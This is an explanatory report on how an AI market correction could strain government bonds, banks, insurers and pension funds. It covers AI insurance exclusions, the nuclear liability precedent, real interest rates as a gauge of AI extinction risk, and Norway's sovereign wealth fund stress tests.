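In most share crashes of the past 25 years, government bonds rose because investors wanted safety and expected central banks to cut interest rates. But bonds can fall along with shares if inflation or doubt about a government's finances causes the crash, since both push yields up. Long-term yields in the euro area had reached two-decade highs by November 2026, and the ECB warned that banks and non-banks could lose money on the government bonds they own, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming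 risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

Hedge funds that hold these bonds with borrowed money can make such a fall worse. The Bank of England notes that many of them follow similar strategies in several countries. Its market contacts suggested that hedge funds cutting their debts had helped to push up French yields in 2026, although this had little effect on other countries' bonds.

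High yields also leave governments less money for a rescue. Suppose a government's debt equals a year's GDP, and nominal GDP grows by 4% a year. If the government pays 3% interest on average, it can run a deficit of about 1% of GDP, excluding interest, without its debt growing faster than the economy. If it pays 5%, it needs a surplus of about 1%. In Britain, that difference of 2% of GDP is about £60 billion a year. Interest costs rise gradually, because existing bonds keep their rates until they mature, but investors can anticipate the increase. An AI correction would make this worse by reducing growth and tax revenue.

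Before the 2008 financial crisis, Ireland's public debt was only about a quarter of GDP. During the crisis, the government guaranteed its banks' debts, and rescuing the banks cost about €64 billion, around 40% of GDP. By the end of 2010, Ireland needed emergency loans from the European Union and the IMF. Its public debt reached about 120% of GDP. Several large governments now owe nearly that much before any rescue, although those that borrow in their own currency can count on their central bank in a way that Ireland could not.

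Heavy investment in AI may be raising governments' interest costs. Developers, chip makers and data-centre operators need so much money that they compete with governments and other borrowers for the world's savings. The Bank of England estimates that AI companies together now borrow more than the British government. It thinks this demand may be pushing up global real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

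The Bank gives more weight to causes other than AI. In Britain, it says, yields rose mainly because high energy prices and resilient growth led investors to expect higher central bank rates. In some other countries, especially France, fiscal and political uncertainty mattered more. The Bank does not say how much AI contributes, and the effect would be hard to isolate while energy prices are also rising. If AI's contribution is large, an AI correction would give governments some relief, because companies would borrow less and real interest rates would fall just when governments needed to borrow more.

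### Why separate problems can strike together

In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England argued that several vulnerabilities had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. One reason is that a rise in interest rates lowers the value of AI shares, makes refinancing more expensive for data centres and software companies, raises some households' mortgage payments and adds to governments' interest bills. A single rise in rates can therefore trigger what an investor might list as four separate risks.

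The same firms also connect otherwise largely unrelated markets. A hedge fund may hold AI shares and French government bonds, and borrow against both from the same bank. A loss on either can force it to sell the other. AI companies' debt adds to these connections, and the ECB warned that a change in market mood could spread losses beyond shares, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

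Suppose three such problems each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. If they are unrelated, all three occur together once in 1,000 years. Now suppose interest rates have a 15% chance of rising sharply, and each problem is 50% likely if they do and 3% likely if they don't. Each problem still has about a 10% chance overall, but all three now occur together about once in 53 years.

These figures are invented, and neither central bank gives a probability of its own. Not every problem makes the others worse. For example, an AI correction would probably reduce inflation, which would help borrowers with variable-rate mortgages. The central banks' argument is stronger when the first shock is a rise in interest rates than when it is disappointment about AI alone.

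### The case that banks would hold

A market slump does much more damage if banks stop lending, but banks are far stronger than they were in 2008. International rules at that time required core capital (broadly, shareholders' money) of only 2% of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Reforms after the crisis raised this to 7%, including a buffer that banks may use in bad times. Large euro area banks had about 16% in 2025. A bank at that level can lose about 9% of its risk-weighted assets before its capital falls below 7%, though most banks face additional requirements specific to them. Large banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

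Regulators can relax some of these requirements in a crisis. Every country in the EU's banking union has a capital buffer that it can release. If a regulator releases a 1% buffer, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets can absorb €1 billion of losses without having to cut lending to stay within the rules. The ECB recommends keeping these buffers for now, arguing that they are not holding back lending. The Bank of England kept its 13% capital benchmark for major banks in November but planned to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News.

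This is a strong case that banks could survive large losses, including those from an AI correction of the size investors usually discuss, but a weaker case that they could avoid a panic. Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements in March 2023, but its customers had lost confidence, and the Swiss authorities had to arrange a takeover within days.

Well-capitalised banks also can't stop an indebted hedge fund from selling. Protections against system-wide risks are less developed for non-banks than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms* reports that the Bank of England is preparing changes to the gilt repo market to limit the risks from hedge funds.

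The gilt market kept trading normally through a larger test earlier in the year. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts fell by about 40% between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, mostly in the five weeks after war began in the Middle East, according to the Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026). Funds can therefore repay a lot of debt within weeks without causing a crisis, at least when they do not all have to do it within days.

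When investors had to sell within days, central banks stepped in. In March 2020, investors who needed cash sold even US government bonds, and the Federal Reserve bought roughly $1 trillion of them within a few weeks. Such purchases are more awkward when inflation is high, because they put money into the economy while the central bank is trying to restrain spending. The Bank of England bought gilts in 2022, when inflation was about 10%, but it announced from the start that the purchases would be temporary, kept raising interest rates, and had sold the bonds by the following January.

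## Losses too large to insure or to price

Companies that fear a large accident usually buy insurance. An insurer collects a modest payment from many customers and compensates the few who suffer a loss. This works badly when one AI model causes thousands of losses at once, and it doesn't work at all if a catastrophe leaves nobody to pay claims or receive them.

### What a shared model does to the premium

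Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer expects 100 a year and will almost never receive more than 140. It therefore needs $140 million, which comes from premiums and shareholders. If shareholders want an 8% annual return on their money, each customer has to pay about $10,300, before the insurer's running costs.

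Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, which fails in one year out of 50 and causes half of them to claim. Nobody claims in the other 49 years. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer must have $5 billion ready. The premium rises to about $46,000 for cover that pays out an average of $10,000 a year. Most customers would refuse to pay that much, so the insurer has to cap its payments or exclude the risk.

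Insurers pass some large shared losses to reinsurers, which insure insurers. A reinsurer can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes because the two rarely strike in the same year. A faulty AI model could cause claims in both places on the same day. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake.

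Cyber insurance already faces potential losses too large to cover. Annual premiums worldwide total roughly $16 billion. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a hypothetical attack on payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, more than 200 times as much. Actual events have been far smaller, and insurers have paid only part of the cost. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10–20% of it, because the companies' policies had deductibles and low limits.

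### Cover that nobody meant to sell

Many insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, and insurers call this silent cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involved AI, and an errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work, could pay for faulty software. An insurer with silent policies may therefore have sold AI cover without charging for it or checking how many customers use the same model. If it sold several policies to one hospital group, all of them could pay out after a single AI system gives patients the wrong treatment.

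Insurers have already faced large claims because they failed to exclude cyber attacks from property policies. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under such policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but courts in New Jersey disagreed, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

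Silent cover for AI was still common in September 2026. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. This also hurts customers, who may learn only after an accident that their insurer disputes the claim.

### Insurers write AI out

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

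The broadest of these exclusions, CG 40 47, applies to general liability insurance, which pays when a business harms other people. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A second form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to product liability policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the magazine that insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use the forms.

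Verisk's definition of generative AI is broad. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as covering any machine-based learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses". That includes every frontier model and perhaps even a simple credit-scoring program, if a score counts as a response.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase US courts often read broadly. Suppose an employee drafts an advertisement with AI and rewrites half of it, and the rewritten half defames a competitor. The insurer could argue that the advertisement would not exist without the AI, while the policyholder could argue that a person wrote the harmful words. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the exclusions cover.

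By November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and most customers hadn't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risk and so gains from concern about it, argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Both accounts rest on the impressions of people in the trade rather than counts of policies. In Britain, by contrast, some insurers now state expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

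Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sell separate AI policies, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars at most. That may be enough for a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but not for a frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

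Exclusions make insurers safer, but somebody else bears the loss. If an AI system injures a hospital's patients and the hospital's policy excludes the claims, the hospital has less money to repay its bank. For an asset owner that holds the insurer's shares and the hospital's bonds, the exclusion only moves the loss from one part of the portfolio to another. Lenders may also refuse to lend to borrowers without cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many commercial policies and some property deals stalled. In 2002 Congress agreed that the federal government would share future terrorism losses with insurers.

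### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator had to buy $50–65 million of private insurance, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), and the federal government covered losses above that. The law also capped the total for each accident. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) puts the cap at $560 million between 1959 and 1982.

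Congress later replaced most of the government's layer with contributions that reactor operators must make after a large accident. By 2024 each site carried $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceeded that amount, every operator would have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Many European countries use the Paris Convention, which requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

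*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Only developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents, even if they had taken reasonable care, and the law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Trout reasons that a bankrupt developer can't pay, so a company worth $50 billion has the same reason to avoid a $50 billion accident as a $500 billion one, because either would ruin it. Compulsory insurance would make it pay for some of the larger risk in advance. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, and the pool could then inspect developers and fund safety research without competitors benefiting for free.

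Decades of profitable nuclear insurance don't show that insurers can price a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers price the risk they carry well, while policy limits shield them from the worst losses. Japan required ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima site. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the 2011 accident at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much, and most of the money had to come from elsewhere.

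AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that matter to an insurer. Engineers know what a reactor contains and where it is, whereas customers run copies of an AI model worldwide. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which recommends the comparison, acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. The shared industry layer would also be weaker. Dozens of reactor owners can contribute after an accident, and most have other income. If five AI developers had to raise $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion just as investors were selling its shares. Capped liability with public backing could work for a large AI accident, but only if the government could still tax and borrow.

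### When a portfolio model stops making sense

The gravest AI scenarios are mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to create a pathogen or disable essential services, and loss of control, in which people can't stop AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. Neither has happened. Financial models can help analyze milder versions of these disasters but are of almost no use for the worst.

| Outcome | What survives | What a loss estimate can show |
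|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 1% of people | Governments, courts and markets, perhaps after a closure | Insurance claims, falls in share prices, shortages of cash |
| States collapse, or whoever controls the AI ignores property rights | Most people, but not the means to enforce their claims | Who owned what beforehand |
| Humanity dies out | No owners or beneficiaries | Nothing of use |

Pandemics are part of insurers' ordinary planning. Standard European rules require life insurers to hold capital against a year in which an extra 1.5 in every 1,000 policyholders die. For an insurer that would lose €100 billion if all its policyholders died, that is a loss of €150 million. An engineered pandemic that killed an extra 1% of them would cost it €1 billion, a severe but calculable loss. In 2020 US shares fell by 34% in about five weeks as Covid-19 spread, but markets stayed open and prices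 recovered by August.

The possible loss of property rights is a harder problem. In 1918 the Bolshevik government cancelled the Russian state's debts, and investors who had estimated the chance of a missed payment found their bonds worthless. Foreign bondholders who also owned American shares kept some of their wealth. A worldwide loss of control over AI might leave no country where assets were safe. Even a fund that owned shares in the company whose AI had taken over might have no court to enforce its claim to the profits.

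Expected loss is a meaningless measure of extinction risk. A portfolio model treats extinction as a total loss, so a 1% chance of it adds 1% of the fund's value to the expected loss. A 5% chance of a 20% fall in the fund's value adds the same amount, but a pension fund's members would not regard the two risks as equally bad. Economists can try to value human survival directly, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth against extinction risk, finds that the results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

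### What interest rates should show

Investors might still reveal through their trading how likely they think such outcomes are. In early 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued for looking at the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Yields on government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices measure this rate fairly directly.

Their argument begins with the reason people save, which is to have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be dead next year has no use for savings. Someone who expects to be ten times richer has little use for them either, because an extra dollar is worth more to her now. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. A standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

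r = ρ + m + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. Chow and colleagues include m in ρ, but making it a separate term shows the size of its effect. A lender who sees a 1% yearly chance that nobody will be alive to use the repayment wants about one percentage point more interest. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives these rates.

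| What investors expect | m | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| A 1% yearly chance of extinction | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Growth twice as fast | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31% |

Chow and colleagues fed a well-known forecast of AI progress into a version of the real-rate formula that allows for uncertainty. In their model, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, had a 2–4% chance of arriving each year. Its arrival brought a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% yearly growth. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. When the model assumed a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. With the same chance within five years, it rose by 13 points.

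The last step in the argument is that markets forecast well, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed that shares in lithium producers had jumped by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the use of lithium was secret. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years and didn't think it especially likely even within 30 to 50 years. If investors were wrong, traders could make a great deal of money by betting on a rise in rates.

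### How good is the evidence?

Real interest rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher, but the relationship is loose. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts in many countries. In the data from inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. Expected growth explained only 21–27% of the variation in those rates, and 1% in a larger sample that used ordinary bonds. Explosive growth might outweigh the other influences on rates, but a modest acceleration would be hard to detect in interest rates.

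Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to extinction risk. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less when they expect a short life, but not that bond investors act on a remote danger to everyone.

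Fear of a severe disaster lowers interest rates, the opposite of the effect of fear of extinction, because people who expect to survive but be poorer want safe savings. With relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 30% lowers the real rate by about two percentage points, provided the government still repays its bonds. A 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about two points. If investors fear both, the effects could cancel out and leave the rate unchanged.

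Faster growth might not raise rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add healthy years of life, an extra dollar could be as valuable in a rich future as it is today, and people would have no reason to save less. This objection doesn't apply to extinction risk.

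### The higher yields of 2026

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. The ten-year US real yield was about 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Taken alone, a rise of 1.3 points could mean that investors had come to see a 1.3% yearly chance of extinction, or that they expected growth to be 1.3 points faster.

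There are more ordinary explanations for the rise in real rates, including higher central bank rates and worries about public debt. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, Halperin attributed the rise mainly to central banks' fight against inflation. He thought borrowing for data centres had probably added to it. That borrowing raises rates whether or not the data centres ever transform the economy. Halperin thought rates were still too low for investors to believe strongly in explosive growth soon, but that rates couldn't show whether investors expected growth of 5% or 2–3%.

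Two studies tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by measuring them around the release of new models, and both found that yields fell. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) used four estimates of the long-run real rate, which had risen by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their low points to September 2025. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.28 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remained unexplained. The data end before the rise of 2026.

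Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. The result is fairly firm for the three weeks on either side of a release and weaker for six. It suggests that investors take AI seriously, although under the simple argument yields should have risen.

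Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with γ at 2, the average fall could mean that investors expected consumption to grow about 0.05 points a year more slowly, or that they saw the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, as about 0.1 points lower. Other explanations don't require lower growth expectations. For example, AI may enrich people who save a lot, or make government bonds safer by raising future tax revenue.

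Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day can test whether changes in perceived extinction risk alone explain how bond prices moved around AI model releases. Extinction would make both bonds worthless, so a change in its perceived probability should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. At longer maturities the ratio did change, so perceived extinction risk can't be the only explanation.

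### A bet that may never pay

Even investors who are sure that AI will end the world may have little effect on bond prices. If the yield on a 20-year inflation-linked bond with a single final payment rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price would fall by 44%, and a trader who had bet against it would make a large profit. But she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. If AI kills everyone without warning, she will have paid for the bet and gained nothing. Alchian's lithium investors didn't have this problem, because the world went on and they could sell their shares.

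Chow and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if the catastrophe is sudden and investors fail to anticipate it. They also argue that someone who expects a catastrophe could borrow and spend the money now, and would benefit even if nobody else ever agreed. That is right in principle, but few people can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate. A household paying 10% on a personal loan gains little from the Treasury's ability to borrow at 3% after inflation.

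Professional investors have more money but shorter horizons. A fund manager whose clients review performance every year can't easily hold a losing position for ten years. Insurers and pension funds buy long-term bonds to match what they owe, whatever their staff believe about AI, and many workers have to contribute to a pension. This saving holds interest rates down, and it continues even if some savers expect the worst from AI.

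A trader who bet at the end of 2022 that real rates would rise had probably made money by December 2026, but that doesn't show she was right about AI. Investors also can't tell from the level of rates whether to be hopeful or worried. In Chow and colleagues' model, the rate is 5.8% if transformative AI has no chance of causing extinction and only slightly higher, 6.3%, if it is certain to.

Bond yields are most informative about extreme and imminent change. If most investors were confident that growth would reach 30% within a few years, real rates near 3% would be very hard to explain. Smaller risks would barely affect yields. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If the whole 10% were a chance of extinction spread evenly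 over 30 years, the annual extinction risk, m, would be about 0.35%. The 30-year nominal yield fell by more than that between 5 October and 23 November 2026, from 5.66% to 5.30%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

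## Stress tests and ten-year scenarios

An asset owner can estimate what an AI shock would cost, even though investors can't infer from bond yields how likely one is. A stress test estimates the losses an institution would suffer in a specified adverse scenario. For example, it can show that a fund would lose a third of its value if share prices halved, but it doesn't estimate the probability of that fall.

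### From a story to a loss figure

The simplest stress test replays an old crisis by applying that period's changes in share prices, interest rates and property prices to today's holdings. Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund, publishes such figures every year. Its *Stress testing* estimates that a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cost the fund 29.8% of its value at the end of 2025, and a repeat of January to September 2002, late in the dot-com crash, 12.5%.

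A replay can't cover a crisis unlike any before it, so the fund's staff also write their own scenarios. They turn each story into changes in five things that drive returns:

- the growth of dividends
- the equity risk premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares
- expected inflation
- real interest rates
- the term premium, which is the extra yield investors demand for lending for a long time

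They then estimate how strongly each type of asset responds to each driver, reprice the assets and add up the gains and losses.

The Gordon growth model, P = D/(r − g), illustrates this for shares. The required return r is roughly the yield on long-term government bonds plus the equity risk premium. Suppose an AI correction changes the inputs as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's dividends | 100 | 80 |
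| Government bond yield | 4.5% | 3% |
| Equity risk premium | 3% | 6% |
| Dividend growth | 4.5% | 4% |
| Value of the shares | 3,333 | 1,600 |

The shares lose 52%. A typical bond portfolio gains about 6% when yields fall by one percentage point, so here it gains 9%. A fund with 70% in shares and 30% in bonds loses about 34%.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the risk premium rises to 5% instead of 6%, the shares lose 40% and the fund loses 25%. Nobody can know in advance whether 5% or 6% is right.

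### Norway's AI correction

In the fund's AI scenario, spending on AI fails to deliver productivity gains. Investors expect less cash from companies and demand a higher risk premium. The losses spread to other markets as shareholders cut their spending and borrowers struggle to raise money. Shares fall by 53%, bonds gain 10%, and real assets (mostly property) lose 16%. In billions of kroner, the total is

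−7,888 + 582 − 133 = −7,439.

The fund loses 35% of its value of 21,286 billion kroner, or about $767 billion, according to *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation*. The gain on bonds offsets only 7% of the losses on other assets.

The same article puts the fund's holdings in the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology companies, at $261 billion. If those shares alone fell by 60%, the fund would lose about 7% of its value. Most of the 35% therefore comes from assuming that an AI correction would also drag down nearly every other company.

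The fund tested three other scenarios, as well as a milder AI correction a year earlier.

| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Real assets | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction, end of 2024 | −29% | +9% | −7% | −18% |
| AI correction, end of 2025 | −53% | +10% | −16% | −35% |
| Fragmented world | −49% | −5% | −27% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −34% | −32% |
| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −21% | −20% |

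In the fragmented world scenario, countries split into rival trade blocs and raise tariffs. Shares fall less than in the AI correction, but the fund loses more because inflation stays high and bonds lose value too.

Journalists still quote the older AI figure. In August 2026 DW reported an estimated loss of around 18%, which comes from the previous edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*. Norges Bank's letter to the finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), gives both figures and explains that they come from successive tests.

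The fund's estimated loss rose from about 18% to 35% in a year, almost entirely because the newer test assumed a harsher shock. Applying the older price falls to the holdings at the end of 2025 again gives a loss of about 18%, so the fund's exposure to AI had not doubled. The fund's staff chose the harsher shock because AI investment had grown and become more concentrated, but the difference in results shows how much a stress test depends on judgement.

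The fund has since suffered a smaller fall. After returning 9.4% in the first half of 2026 (Chief Investment Officer, *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*), it lost about 8%, or more than $160 billion, in a little over four months, mainly on US companies (Money.pl, *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości*, 2026). The Money.pl article appeared on 6 November, before the worst week of that month's sell-off.

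### If central banks can't cut interest rates

The fund's staff assume that central banks respond to an AI correction by cutting short-term rates, and that long-term yields also fall somewhat. The 10% gain on bonds would require yields to fall by more than one and a half percentage points, unless part of the gain is interest income. But central banks were raising rates in late 2026.

If bonds merely kept their value, the fund would lose 38% instead of 35%. If they fell by 14.4%, as in the fund's replay of the 2022 rate rises, it would lose about 41.5%. Shares would probably fall further. In the invented example above, they lose 63% instead of 52% if the bond yield stays at 4.5%. Inflation might raise companies' dividends, though, which would offset part of the extra loss.

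The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a slump in which central banks have to raise interest rates. Geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, technology hardware becomes scarce, and energy prices jump. UK inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7%. US shares fall by about 35% in the first year, and UK technology shares lose half their value within two years. Riskier British companies pay about 18% to borrow. Governments already have large debts and can do little to help, and their own borrowing costs rise sharply.

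Investors mark down software companies that AI might replace, while expensive energy and scarce hardware slow AI companies' development of new models. Five years after the shock, shares in the worst-hit industries are still about 35% below their starting level.

The Bank designed this scenario to examine private markets, and AI doesn't cause the slump in it. An AI correction alone would probably let central banks cut rates, so the danger is a correction during an energy shock like the one in 2026.

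### What ten years change

Most stress tests cover a few years at most, but a pension fund has to pay pensions for decades. If an event has a chance p of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 3% yearly chance becomes 26% over ten years. A 1% chance becomes 10%, and a 5% chance becomes 40%.

The years may not be independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI shares are in a bubble, which has a 10% chance of bursting each year, and a 70% chance that they are fairly priced and won't crash. The chance of a crash in the first year is still 3%, but over ten years it is only about 20%, because each calm year makes it more likely that there was no bubble.

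Norges Bank's *Vedlegg A Volatilitetsdemping*, a set of appendices to a letter about the fund's bonds, estimates how often large falls would occur if the future resembled the past. It describes 2,000 simulated 50-year histories based on US share and bond returns since 1973. In 7.7% of them, the fund's largest fall was between 34% and 36%, about the size of the AI correction, which put those histories among the worst quarter. If a quarter of 50-year histories include a fall at least that large, the chance over ten years is about 6%. That figure covers crashes of every kind in one very successful market, so it is not the probability of an AI correction.

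Funds also take a long time to recover from large losses. A fund that loses 35% needs a 54% gain to get back to where it started. That takes almost nine years at a real return of 5% a year, and more than 14 years at 3%.

The recovery could be faster if shares fell mainly because investors became nervous, since their confidence can return. In the invented example, if the risk premium and the bond yield return to their old levels but companies never earn the dividends investors had expected, the shares recover only part of their 52% loss. They are still worth 31% less than before the crash, because waiting does not restore the lost dividends.

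### Payouts, contributions and taxes

The timing of a crash also matters for a fund that pays money out. Suppose a fund starts with 100, loses 35% in one year and earns 6% in each of the other nine. It makes or receives payments at the end of each year.

| Value after ten years | Crash in year 1 | Crash in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No payments in or out | 110 | 110 |
| Pays out 4 a year | 57 | 76 |
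| Receives 4 a year | 163 | 144 |

A fund that pays out more than it receives is worse off if the crash comes early, because it has less money left to benefit from the recovery. A young pension scheme that receives more than it pays out is better off, because it buys shares at low prices. But its contributions come from wages, so if AI displaces its members, the scheme may lose those contributions while shares are cheap.

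In August, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, applied similar reasoning to Norway in *The Finance Speech* (2026). Under the country's fiscal rule, the government should spend no more than 3% of the fund each year, which is the fund's expected real return. That money pays for a quarter of the national budget. Tangen imagined a crisis like the Great Depression, in which the fund's shares lose at least 80% of their value. The fund would lose more than 12,000 billion of its 22,000 billion kroner, and yearly spending from it would have to fall from 579 billion to about 290 billion. The difference is as much as Norway spends on defence and on running all its hospitals.

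Tangen warned that tax revenue could fall at the same time, while more people claimed unemployment benefits. The government would then want to take more from the fund when the fund could least afford it. If the government kept taking 579 billion kroner a year from a fund of 9,700 billion that earned 3%, and no new oil money came in, the fund would shrink to about 6,400 billion in ten years and run out after about 24. Even if the government kept to the 3% rule, the fund would only hold its value, because the government would spend the fund's whole return each year.

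Tangen's 80% figure is a thought experiment and much harsher than the 53% in the fund's own test. Tangen also said that central banks now have tools they lacked in 1929, such as emergency lending, which make another depression less likely. A fall to 10,000 billion kroner would only return the fund to its 2019 size, but it would hurt more now because the government has come to rely on a much larger fund.

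A crash also creates a need for cash. The fund aims to keep about 70% of its money in shares, and the AI correction would reduce that to about 50%. To return to 70% at once, the fund would have to buy about 2,700 billion kroner of shares, or 13% of the fund's value before the crash. In Norges Bank's simulations, the need is 6.5%, partly because maturing bonds provide some of the cash. A fund with enough wealth to survive a crash can therefore still have too few assets it can sell quickly.

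### Four ten-year scenarios

The table shows how prices would probably react at first in four different futures. Credit here means corporate bonds and loans.

| Scenario | Shares | Government bonds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment: AI earns much less than investors expect | Down | Up if central banks cut rates, down if inflation stops them | Down, especially for data centres |
| Rapid displacement: AI takes over much paid work in a few years | Up or down, depending on who keeps the profits | Up at first, down if governments borrow heavily to support people | Down |
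| Severe cyber event: payments stop for days or weeks | Down | Up, if investors can still trade them | Down |
| Broad gains: productivity and wages rise together | Up | Down, as real interest rates rise | Slightly up |

Credit does badly in three of the four scenarios. It gains little in the other because a lender gets back at most the loan and the interest. Shares could gain much more from broad prosperity. Government bonds help in some bad scenarios, but only under conditions that an asset owner doesn't control.

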